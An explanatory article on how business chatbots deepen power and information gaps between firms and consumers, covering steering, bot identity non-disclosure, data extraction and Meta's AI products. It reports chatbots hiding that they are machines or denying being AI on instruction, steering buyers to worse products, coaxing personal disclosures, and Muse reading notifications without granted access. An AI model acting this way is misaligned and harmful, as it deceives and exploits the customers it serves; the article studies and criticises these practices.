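# Business chatbots and the imbalance of power and information between firms and consumers

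## Business chatbots and the imbalance between firm and customer

A business chatbot is a program that converses with consumers in text or speech on behalf of the firm that operates it. Shops, banks, airlines and telephone companies use chatbots to answer questions, recommend products, take orders and deal with complaints. The first notable chatbots date from the 1960s, but for a long time the commercial ones did little more than match keywords to prepared answers. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can produce a fitting reply to almost anything a customer types, so the exchange now resembles a conversation with a shop assistant or call-centre employee.

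The firm arranges the conversation between a customer and its chatbot. It picks the program, writes the instructions, decides what the program may do and keeps the record, while the customer only brings a question.

### How a business chatbot works

Many firms build their chatbots on a language model rented from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. When a customer sends a message, the firm's software assembles a longer text and passes it to the model. This text begins with the firm's instructions, called a system prompt, which set the bot's name and tone, list subjects to avoid, and may name the products to promote first. The software can then add passages from the firm's help pages, details from the customer's record (past orders, the current tariff, an open complaint) and the conversation so far. The customer normally sees only the model's reply.

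Instructions in ordinary language can closely shape a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI models traded employees' belongings, one participant asked for a representative that would talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The model advertised a plush dog with remarks about drought and dust storms. A retailer can similarly use one sentence to ask its bot to mention the extended warranty before the repair service.

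On its own, a language model only produces text. To change anything outside the chat window, it needs what engineers call tools. The model writes a structured request, such as a refund of 30 euros on a given order, and the firm's software carries it out if the firm allows requests of that kind. One shop may permit refunds up to 50 euros and another none. If the firm has built no tool for cancelling, the bot can discuss cancellation but can't cancel the contract. The firm's settings also control the handoff, the transfer of a customer to a human employee. The firm may offer it on request, after several failed answers, only during office hours, or never.

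Chatbot software can store every message with its time and link it to an account. A firm with a million stored conversations can look up which wording closed a sale, where people gave up, and what they mentioned in passing. The customer has only their own conversation and may lose it when they close the window. *The chatbot revolution* (2022), a chapter in a marketing handbook, presents this data as one of the attractions of chatbots, saying that companies may improve their service and "gather vast amounts of accurate data" at the same time.

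### Knowing more and controlling more

Information asymmetry occurs when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. In a simple model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so selling any car could benefit both sides. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality p/2 and is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price drives away the better cars, and raising it above 2 brings out no better ones, so no cars are sold at any price.

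Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheats take from buyers and the honest business that disappears because buyers cannot recognise it. By the same reasoning, a firm whose chatbot gives straight advice could lose business because of firms whose chatbots do not.

Power asymmetry exists where one party can set the options, pace and outcome of a dealing and the other can do little to change them. Power asymmetry and information asymmetry can each occur without the other, and in two of Akerlof's cases the better-informed side is in the weaker position. The owner of a good used car knows more about it than any buyer but still cannot get its true value. Americans over 65 knew more about their own health than insurers did, but had great difficulty buying medical insurance because the insurers decided whether to offer a policy.

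A firm can have power over a customer even when it hides nothing. For example, a customer who wants to leave a gym may know the price, the terms and the end date as well as the gym does, but can cancel only through a chat window that offers three discounts before it offers cancellation.

### A recommendation that costs the customer two

A chatbot that recommends products can combine the two. Suppose a shop sells two vacuum cleaners, A and B. The figures below are invented, and "worth" means a product's value to one particular customer minus its price.

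| Product | Worth to the customer | Earned by the firm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 |

If the bot recommends B and the customer buys it, the firm is 3 better off and the customer 2 worse off than if the customer had bought A. This is steering, which means using ranking, wording or argument to move a customer towards the option the firm prefers.

Because the total rises by 1, both sides could gain from an open deal. The firm could admit that it prefers to sell B and take 2.5 off the price, which would leave the customer with 10.5 and the firm with 2.5. Hidden steering lets the firm avoid the discount. The firm would have the same incentive to steer even if the total fell. If B were worth only 4 to the customer, the total would be 9 instead of 12, but the firm would still earn its extra 3 as long as the customer bought B.

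The customer has little way of knowing that B was the worse choice. The margins are in the firm's accounts and the instruction is in the system prompt, where the customer can't see them. Having used neither machine, the customer also can't tell whether "B would suit you best" is true. B works and is worth 8 to the customer, who never spends a year with A to compare and may well leave a friendly review. Over 10,000 such customers, the firm gains 30,000 and the customers lose 20,000 in total, but no single loss is large enough to complain about.

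Salespeople on commission have long steered customers in this way. But a shop has to persuade its staff one at a time, and some of them will take pity on a customer. An instruction to a chatbot applies in every conversation from the moment the firm saves it, and the firm can then use the chat logs to see how well it worked. Researchers have tested this kind of steering on people using a book-shopping assistant.

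### From market manipulation to digital asymmetry

Legal scholars had a theory of such practices before capable chatbots existed. In 1999 Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for the exploitation of predictable errors of judgement, such as reading $9.99 as nearer to nine dollars than to ten. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, described it as "nudging for profit" and argued that digital commerce would make it far more potent. Consumers now reach the market through technology that somebody else designed, so the firm has a record of what each person looked at, bought and almost bought. The firm also controls the whole encounter, from the contract terms to the screen layout, and can choose when to approach a customer, whereas a shopkeeper had to wait for somebody to come in.

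Calo thought that a firm with enough data could look for the particular way each customer acts irrationally, rather than rely on the few dozen biases that psychologists have documented. Calo also expected "disclosure ratcheting", in which firms learn more and more about consumers by getting them to disclose more. This was years before language models, but a program that asks friendly follow-up questions is an obvious way to get those disclosures.

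Calo granted that the harm up to then had been marginal, such as a slightly higher price or an impulse purchase. Competition is a reason to expect worse. Hanson and Kysar argued that if some firms profit from consumers' biases, firms that abstain may lose the market to them.

Much of this works through manipulative interface designs, often called dark patterns, which push or trick users into choices they did not intend. Common forms include subscriptions that renew unless the user finds the right menu and extra items added to the basket without the user asking. Calo gives two milder examples from Apple. The company redrew a progress bar so that downloads seemed quicker, and after complaints about poor reception, it reportedly enlarged the iPhone's signal bars until one bar looked about as big as two had before. A chat window has few buttons to hide, so manipulative design has to use other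 means, such as the order in which a bot mentions options or a question repeated after the customer has answered no.

European scholars went further and questioned the law's view of the consumer. EU law judges commercial practices by their effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, with exceptions for groups it regards as vulnerable, for example because of their age. In *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues (2021) argued that almost everyone is potentially vulnerable online. An online firm collects data continuously and can change what one customer or all customers see at any time. It can test two versions side by side, keep the one that sells more, and repeat the process. The firm learns more about what influences its customers with each test, and more about each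 customer the longer they stay.

The report also distinguishes being vulnerable to harm from suffering it. According to Helberger and colleagues, a customer is already vulnerable when a firm holds a profile of the arguments that work on them, even if it never uses that profile, because the firm could use it at any time.

They use the term "digital asymmetry" for the structural disadvantage that every online consumer faces because the firm controls the data and the interface design. They considered "digital weakness" but dropped it, partly because no consumer wants that label. They preferred "asymmetry" to "imbalance" because it directs attention to how the technology is used rather than to misconduct by a stronger party. The concept is broader than information asymmetry. They argue that more information cannot fix the problem, because consumers cannot understand the system however much a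 firm discloses, and that rules against misleading statements are therefore ineffective. They would rather reverse the burden of proof, so that the trader has to show that a practice is fair.

I is too strong a claim for simple cases.

A customer who read "we earn more than twice as much on B" beside the recommendation would still not understand the software but would know enough to ask about A. Helberger and colleagues have a stronger case when a chatbot tries different arguments on different people, because customers would not learn from a general notice which argument the software had selected for them, or why.

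The idea has since entered policy debate in Brussels. *Digital fairness for consumers*, a later study that BEUC also commissioned, treats it as a legal concept, and BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) estimates that unfair digital practices cause at least 7.9 billion euros in financial harm a year. BEUC campaigns for stricter law, and the figure covers digital practices in general, so it is of little use for judging the harm from chatbots.

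### Davida's paper on business chatbots

Zanda Davida, a legal scholar at the University of Latvia, applied the argument to chatbots in *Chatbots by business vis-à-vis consumers* (2021). Davida lists five risks: manipulation, aggressive commercial practices (in EU law, harassment, coercion or undue influence), intrusion into privacy, exploitation of a consumer's vulnerabilities, and automated decisions based on biased or discriminatory results. A chatbot could exploit a vulnerability by, for example, pressing an offer when someone is in a certain emotional state.

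Davida compared statutes, official guidance, the experience of different countries and research on consumer behaviour, and found several gaps in EU consumer law. To close them, Davida proposed, among other changes, that the law count people as vulnerable when the digital setting makes them so, and that authorities have the right to examine how a chatbot works. Davida also favoured voluntary codes of good practice. The EU AI Act, then only a proposal, required only minimal transparency for chatbots.

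The six-page paper, published almost a year before ChatGPT, is a lawyer's forecast and contains no measurements of its own. Its description of the asymmetry as "new" is open to argument, because commission already gives human salespeople interests that can conflict with the customer's. The difference in power is a better reason to call it new. A human clerk can bend a rule or fetch the manager, but a chatbot can do only what its tools allow, and the firm limits those tools, writes the script and owns the transcript.

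### The case that chatbots narrow the gap

Firms knew more than their customers long before chatbots, and a chatbot can reduce the difference. Few people read a forty-page insurance policy, but a chatbot with access to the text can tell a customer whether the policy covers a burst pipe. It can also explain the answer again in simpler words and in the customer's own language, without the limited hours and queues of a telephone line. These benefits depend on the answer being right. Galli (2021) also expects the technology to let businesses offer consumers a better service, although the study, *Algorithmic Business and EU Law on Fair Trading*, is otherwise critical of AI in marketing.

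Calo, too, saw advantages for consumers in doing business through technology. A full record of dealings can make fraud easier to detect and reverse, and shoppers can use their phones to compare prices in the store. Conversation also lets customers ask about things that listings don't mention. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), a theoretical model of markets in which software does the searching, gives the example of a caterer whose listing doesn't mention a guest's dietary restriction, which an AI agent can ask about. The answer could also help the next customer, though that depends on what the platform observes and chooses to share.

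Customers can gain real knowledge of a product from a chatbot, but the firm also learns about them from the same conversation, which can widen a different information gap. The balance of power may not change at all. For example, a chatbot can explain the refund rules perfectly but have no way to issue a refund.

### Customers with agents of their own

A more recent reply to the critics is that customers can now use AI agents, programs that search, bargain or buy on a person's behalf. If both firms and customers have them, the imbalance may even out.

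Anthropic tested part of this in December 2025, when its model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded real goods without human intervention. In the version that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, Anthropic gave each participant an even chance of having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

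People with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by the two models scored 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 participants who were represented once by each model in the mixed versions, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. People with the weaker agent were in the same position as the customer who bought B, but they were colleagues trading spare belongings, with no firm on the other side. A commercial setting could turn out better or worse.

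*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated bargaining between buyers' and sellers' agents in consumer markets, similarly found that users with less capable agents lose significant sums to those with stronger ones. Customers can buy access to strong models, so they can in principle match the firm, but those who rely on free models would be more likely to lose money.

Even a capable model may focus on the wrong information. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play buyers and sellers of expert services, where only the seller knows what the buyer needs. Each buyer has either a small problem or a big one. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only the small problem, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. If buyers can check which treatment they received, a seller charging 3 and 7 earns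 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. A seller charging 3 and 9 earns three times as much from the expensive treatment, so a careful buyer should expect to get it whether or not it is needed.

The buyers' agents focused on price levels and neglected these margins. Over 16 rounds, most of them entered the market as prices fell, and the sellers kept cheating. Instructing the sellers' agents to give weight to buyers' welfare or to fair outcomes nearly ended the fraud. In single-round markets, a liability rule that required sellers to solve the problem brought every buyer into the market. Prices were lower and participation was higher than in comparable experiments with people, but buyers' protection against fraud came from the sellers' instructions or the rules, and hardly at all from their own agents' vigilance.

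Better information does not by itself bring a seller more profit, at least with the models studied in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). The paper describes negotiations in which some agents knew the other side's preferences. When only the seller's agent had this knowledge, the buyer's utility rose by about 0.07 and the seller's fell slightly. The sellers' agents had a good idea of what the buyer wanted, but they made concessions without getting anything of equal value in return. A firm with a large log of past conversations could presumably correct this in its own bot.

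None of these experiments set customers' agents against a real firm's chatbot, so the outcome of such a contest is still unknown. It may also not always be clear whether an agent is acting for the customer or the firm. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* mentions Amazon's Rufus alongside OpenAI's Operator as systems that consumers can use to search and compare products for them. But Amazon runs both Rufus and the shop, so a customer who asks Rufus to compare two vacuum cleaners is talking to a business chatbot.

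## A sales bot that did not say it was a bot

A shopper who opens Amazon's Rufus can see that a program will answer, but someone who picks up the phone can't, and the calling firm decides whether to tell them. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) measured how sales are affected by identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with a machine. At a financial services company in Asia, they randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers (6,255, according to the trade publication Document Media) to receive a sales call from either a human worker or a voice chatbot.

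The bot belongs to the generation before today's language models, and its calls were highly structured.

### Six ways to sell a loan

In *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, a summary for marketers, Leeuwis describes how the company called borrowers with high credit scores who had repaid eleven of their twelve monthly instalments, and offered to renew the loan on promotional terms that expired after 24 hours. Call-centre workers in the top fifth by past performance called one group, and workers in the bottom fifth called another. The chatbot, which had a female voice, called four more groups. One of these was never told that the caller was a machine. Of the other three, one was told before the conversation, one at the end of it, and one only after deciding about the loan.

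The bot that did not identify itself sold as well as the top workers and was "four times more effective" than the weak ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. If the bot sold 100 loans without identifying itself, the top workers would sell about 100 from the same number of calls, and the bot that identified itself first would sell about 20. The weak workers would sell 25, or 20 if "four times more effective" means five times as many, as Document Media took it to mean. Luo and colleagues call the weak workers inexperienced, but if the company picked them for poor results, as Leeuwis describes, they were bad at the job and not necessarily new to it.

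More than 56% of customers hung up once the bot had identified itself. If the rest had bought at the usual rate, sales would have fallen from 100 to about 44. They fell to about 20, so the customers who stayed on the line bought only about half as often as customers whose bot did not identify itself (leaving aside people who hang up on any sales call). That is a large drop, given that many of the least interested customers had already hung up.

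### Why customers stopped buying

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. According to Sisodiya (2025), in the student report *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*, the researchers surveyed customers after the calls and separately used voice analysis to measure knowledge and empathy in the recordings. The voice analysis showed that the bot did as well as the top workers when it did not disclose that it was a bot. The researchers then ran a mediation test, which checks whether an effect passes through an intermediate step. Early disclosure lowered customers' opinion of the bot, and the lower opinion was associated with shorter calls and fewer purchases.

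The survey answers are weaker evidence than the fall in sales. The researchers could randomly assign disclosure but not customers' opinions of the bot, and customers who had just been curt with it may well have said afterwards that it seemed ignorant.

Later disclosure did less damage, though accounts differ on how much. Document Media reports no negative consequences when the bot disclosed what it was after the conversation. According to Leeuwis, a bot that disclosed this after the customer's decision did almost as well as a proficient worker, but one that did so at the end of the conversation did worse.

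Customers who already used AI apps also reacted less badly to early disclosure. Leeuwis reports that these customers bought more when the bot identified itself first, but Luo and colleagues claim only that experience reduced the loss. People who used such apps in 2019 may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as age or how readily they borrowed online.

### What silence is worth to the firm

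In an invented example, a firm makes 10,000 calls, its bot sells 1,000 loans without saying it is a bot, and each loan earns the firm 50 euros. If the effect were as large as in the experiment, telling customers at the start of each call that they were talking to a bot would reduce sales to about 200 and cost the firm about 40,000 euros. The firm can avoid this loss without lying, simply by not mentioning that the caller is a bot.

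Leeuwis openly advises marketers to withhold the chatbot's identity at the start and disclose it after the customer has decided. Disclosure then does the firm little harm because it comes too late to affect what the customer does. The firm can still say that it told everyone the truth, but a customer who would have hung up on a machine has by then listened to the whole pitch and perhaps taken the loan. Competition makes it even harder for firms to disclose early, unless the law requires it, as California's 2018 bot law tried to do.

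The bot did not disclose that it was a bot, but customers could tell that the call was meant to sell them a loan. From disclosure they would have learned only what kind of caller it was, whereas a "Sponsored" label discloses the seller's interest in a recommendation.

### Prejudice or good sense

Luo and colleagues lean towards a reading more favourable to firms, in which customers heard a competent pitch and turned it down because of what they believed about machines. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* (2020), Luo traced people's wariness of robots to films such as *The Terminator*. Luo also argued, in INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), that bots increase consumer welfare because firms save on labour and can offer the product for less. If so, a customer who hangs up may miss a good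 loan, and a rule requiring early disclosure would hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

The experiment supports part of this argument. In the voice analysis, the undisclosed bot matched the top workers on knowledge and empathy, so customers' low opinion of the disclosed bot probably did not come from its performance. But the argument also assumes that the loans were good for the customers, which sales counts do not measure. Credit sold with a 24-hour deadline can leave a buyer better or worse off, and borrowers who would have regretted renewing were better off if a dislike of bots led them to decline.

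Consumers also have sensible reasons to treat a machine differently. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), 400 people described a recent customer service episode, and their accounts suggested that chatbots are quicker to reach than live agents but resolve fewer requests. Someone who has had that experience has reason to expect less from a bot, even if this particular one is good. People probably also stay on the line with a human caller partly out of courtesy. A firm that lets its bot pass for a person benefits from that courtesy, even though there is no person on the call to offend.

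Some customers prefer to deal with a chatbot. In research from the Mendoza School of Business, participants imagined shopping at two online pharmacies, one with a human pharmacist and one with a chatbot. More than 80% of those looking for diarrhoea medicine preferred the chatbot. Customers who want a chatbot because they are embarrassed need disclosure as much as those who are wary of chatbots, since neither group can choose between a person and a bot without it.

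### Smaller effects in later studies

Later experiments have found much smaller penalties for disclosure. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice bot call 11,000 truck drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, they report that disclosure at the start of the call reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* had already described the results in September 2023, so this bot also predates current models. The bot was also offering the drivers work, which gave them a reason to keep listening.

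Xu and colleagues also gave the bot interjections and filler words such as "um" and "well". These raised the response probability by more than 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%. The improvement was similar when the bot also said it was a bot. UNC Kenan-Flagler presents this as good news for honest companies, and it does weaken the case for not disclosing the bot. The benefit to drivers is less clear, because they were more likely to give information to the human-sounding bot. A firm could therefore obey a disclosure rule and still use a human manner to get information that people would not have given a plainer bot.

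*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a current kind of chatbot and found no visible penalty for a bot that said it was an AI. The study compared Javo, a sales agent built on a language model, with human chat staff on 20 websites that sell furniture, beauty products, hotel rooms and holiday rentals. Javo's greeting included the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant", and the human chat showed the employee's first name. Among visitors who opened a chat, 11.26% of Javo's and 11.20% of the staff's went on to place an order, make a booking or become a qualified sales lead. Satisfaction scores were 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for the staff.

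Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo and so has an interest in the result. The trial also had no version of Javo that didn't disclose it was a bot, so it can't show how many sales the greeting lost. But an 80% loss is hard to believe in this setting, because without the disclosure Javo would have had to convert about 55% of the people it talked to. One likely reason for the difference from the 2019 result is that website visitors who dislike bots could ignore the chat window, whereas the loan company's bot phoned its customers.

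In the same trial, a conversation with Javo cost 6 cents and one with a human $3.40, or roughly 53 cents and $30 per conversion. Even if disclosure did reduce Javo's conversions by four-fifths, each remaining one would cost less than $3. A firm can replace its staff with an openly disclosed bot and still spend less per conversion. But if disclosure lost it any sales, it would still have an incentive to drop the greeting, because a bot that doesn't disclose itself is just as cheap. Luo's argument about consumer welfare depends on how much of the saving firms pass on in their prices.

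Trust may depend more on whether a chatbot works than on whether users are told it uses AI. *The Impact of GenAI-Disclosure on the Evaluation of Chatbot Conversations*, a student thesis, found that telling users a chatbot used generative AI did not change their trust, but that trust dropped significantly after the chatbot made errors.

The three results, 80%, 11% and nothing visible, come from settings too different to establish a steady decline, though growing familiarity with AI would be a plausible cause of one. One bot sold credit in unsolicited calls, another offered loads to drivers, and the third answered people who had opened a chat themselves. A modern bot that makes cold calls might still lose a lot of sales by identifying itself. Researchers at the University of Cologne registered a related field experiment, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), on whether a small change in framing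 makes customers engage more with fully automated calls.

### Whether customers can tell

A firm benefits from not disclosing that it uses a bot only if customers don't notice. Leeuwis reports that 97% of customers in the 2019 experiment didn't notice the bot, though a short call on a fixed topic gave them few clues.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether people could identify a chatbot when they were trying to. Each judge texted with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges chose the language model GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

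A firm writes its bot's persona, so it can influence how human the bot seems. Its customers also have a harder time spotting a bot than the judges did, because they have no real person on the other half of the screen for comparison and are thinking about something else, such as a late parcel. The judges did best when they wrote something bizarre or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Few customers would try either on somebody who might be a call-centre worker.

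People seem to be better at spotting a bot when they have more time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a human. They used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so time may not explain the whole difference.

AI-generated voices are also hard to recognize. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time. In the institute's own survey of 503 British adults, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

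A customer who is unsure whether a seller is human can ask, but most people do not ask directly. The researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries an imagined conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. People asked directly in only 31% of the replies. Others took an indirect approach, such as asking whether the other party was married or suggesting a video call.

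A chatbot may not admit to being an AI even when a consumer asks it directly. Across the 17 text models in *RealityTest*, the disclosure rate ranged from 8% to 92%. When the researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the models that had disclosed most often, the rate fell to between 3% and 27%. A few months earlier, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Disclosure By Design* that developers should build disclosure into the model's behaviour, because a firm can easily remove a label from a chat window. With the models in *RealityTest*, a firm could also suppress most of this built-in disclosure by adding one line to the system prompt.

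## What firms learn from conversations: Meta AI and website chat

A customer may know that they are typing to a machine but not what the firm does with the conversation afterwards. Suppose somebody writes in a furniture shop's chat window, "I need a mattress by Friday. I've just had a back operation, I'm off work until spring and I can't go over 400 euros."

The message names a product, a deadline and a price limit. A reader can also work out that the writer is in pain, is probably earning less than usual and won't spend a week comparing shops. A firm can have a language model draw the same conclusions from each chat and fill in fields such as budget, health and urgency.

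Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, used a model of this kind, NuExtract, to look for 103 categories of personal information in conversations. NuExtract's agreement with a human reader was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Microsoft Presidio, a well-known older tool, scored 0.32. Firms can therefore search old chat logs for details that earlier software would often have missed.

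The firm then links the details to a person, using the customer's login or, if they aren't logged in, an order number or email address. The chat software supplier, the language model's developer and any advertising business the firm works with may also receive the conversation, although the customer sees only a chat window with the firm's logo.

A log of clicks from the same visit would show that someone sorted the mattresses by price and chose Friday delivery. The shop might guess at a tight budget, but not at an operation. People often tell a chatbot why they want something, and the reason helps a firm predict what they will want next, such as a better office chair or a loan. The price limit is also useful, because how much a buyer is willing to pay is one of the few things that buyers normally know and sellers don't. A bot that has the figure can recommend a mattress at 390 euros without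 mentioning the one at 290.

Clicks are more reliable than chats in one respect, because people can lie to a chatbot more easily than they can fake a purchase. Many chats also contain only an order number and a question about a parcel. But when people do share personal details, removing their names may not protect them. Participants in the study by Zhan and colleagues had agreed to have their conversations published anonymously, but the researchers decided against it because a few career dates can be enough to find someone on LinkedIn.

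### Meta AI and advertising

In October, Meta (2025), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that from 16 December it would use people's spoken and typed exchanges with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads on its platforms. The best known of these features, the assistant Meta AI, had more than a billion monthly users, a figure that Fortune (2025) noted covers all of Meta's apps, not only the separate Meta AI app.

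Unlike the furniture shop's bot, Meta AI has no goods of its own to sell. Meta earns its money from advertisers, who pay it to find likely buyers and don't need to see the conversations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that the assistant would eventually bring in revenue through ads or subscriptions.

Meta gives the example of a user who chats with Meta AI about hiking and might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta compares this to liking a page about hiking, and argues that many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant. That seems fair for hiking, and someone who needs boots may welcome the ad. The comparison is less convincing for a person who asks how to tell their family about a debt, because few people would click "like" on a page about that where their friends could see it.

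Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reviewed the changes to Facebook's privacy policy. Meta collects what people type to its AI, the replies they get, the actions they request, the feedback they give and what other users tell the AI about them. Meta deleted an earlier assurance that it would not give third parties identifying details, such as a username, unless the user had included them in a message. As Gizmodo noted, the old policy already let Meta collect conversations with its AI, and the new one adds that Meta may use them to personalise ads.

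Meta says it does not show people ads based on conversations about their religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The list resembles the categories of sensitive data in EU data protection law. In the mattress example, it would cover the back operation but not the price limit, the deadline or the months off work. Debt, divorce and loneliness are not on the list either, although they may better indicate what a person can be talked into buying. Meta made no similar promise about the posts and videos it recommends.

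Meta wrote only that the change would apply in "most regions". The change initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Elsewhere, Meta began notifying users on 7 October, about ten weeks before the change, but gave them no simple way to refuse. According to Engadget's *How to limit Instagram from using your data for AI and ads*, in the summer of 2026 users still could not keep using Meta AI while excluding their conversations from personalisation. They could type a command to delete the AI's copy of a chat and the details it saved, but this did not opt them out of advertising or model training.

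Users can partly avoid this. People who have not linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts can talk to Meta AI on WhatsApp without affecting what they see on Facebook or Instagram. The Meta AI app also has an Incognito Mode, which processes chats where Meta can't access them, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). That should keep those chats out of advertising too, but users have to know about the mode and switch to it before they say anything private. Meta could reasonably argue that relevant ads pay for a free assistant and that users get a fair trade. Because Meta offers no setting to opt out, it is hard to know how many users would agree.

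### Muse and the accounts it can reach

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, book travel and shop for its user. According to tbreak, it can connect to email, calendars, health and fitness services, smart-home tools, shopping and music. The user chooses which services to connect and, for email, whether Muse may only read messages or also send them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent can make suggestions unprompted and act on details that a person mentioned only once. If the mattress buyer had connected their email, Muse could read about the operation in a letter from the hospital, even if the buyer never mentioned it.

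Meta promises more privacy for Muse than for Meta AI. It says it keeps Muse conversations and the data stored with the agent out of its advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions used to train Meta's models. Muse also has no advertising inside the product, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

However, Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* reports that Meta acknowledged activities such as shopping could "indirectly" influence the ads people see. One likely route is through retailers, which already send Meta information about visits and purchases and could do the same when Muse places the order. Meta has also announced a later version that encrypts a user's data with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". That implies Meta could access the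 data in the version it launched.

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts by Meta employees who were testing Muse. One was chatting about fishing weather when Muse added balances for two bank accounts, although the employee had never discussed banking with it. This looked like a leak of somebody else's data, but Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, reports that such messages turned out to be hallucinations, which the model had made up. A member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions.

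Another employee's complaint involved real data. Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but an app with access to a phone's notifications can read the text when it arrives. The employee said she had not granted this access, and a colleague found that Muse had it by default on Android phones. Meta replied that Android users must opt in, and that employees and the public use different versions of Muse.

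Regulators have begun to question Meta about its AI agent, Muse. Montana's attorney general is leading an investigation by several states and has demanded documents about, among other things, any profile that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life", according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). The investigation has not established that Meta broke the law. In Britain, the data protection regulator told Meta before Muse's November launch that both users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The wider public matters because users' inboxes contain messages from people who never signed up for Muse.

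EPIC, an American privacy group, warns in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. Muse might still help customers get a better deal from other firms, and Meta advertises that it can negotiate, but those firms can refuse to deal with it. Ma reports that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site and that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents act on customers' accounts. Their customers have to keep using the interfaces those firms designed.

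### Chatbots that ask for more

A firm can also instruct its chatbot to ask for personal information, as Calo expected when he wrote about disclosure ratcheting. To test how much people would reveal, Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of twelve bots, which combined three language models with four styles. The benign bots had only a model's standard instructions. The direct bots asked openly for personal details, and the "user-benefits" bots were told to answer the user's question first and then ask. The reciprocal bots went further by offering sympathy, telling short stories about other people's experiences and assuring users that the chat was confidential. Participants could talk about anything and learned the full purpose of the study only at the end.

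People told the benign bots almost nothing about themselves, probably because those bots rarely asked. The direct and user-benefits bots collected the most personal information, in roughly equal amounts. The reciprocal bots collected less, but still significantly more than the benign ones. Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned their health or income.

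The researchers also tried an ordinary form, which invited people to share details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 24% disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a bot designed to ask. 6% answered every question on the form, compared with more than 80% in the chats. The format may explain part of the gap. A form shows all its questions at once, so people can see how much they're being asked to share, and leaving a box empty doesn't feel rude the way ignoring a question in a chat can.

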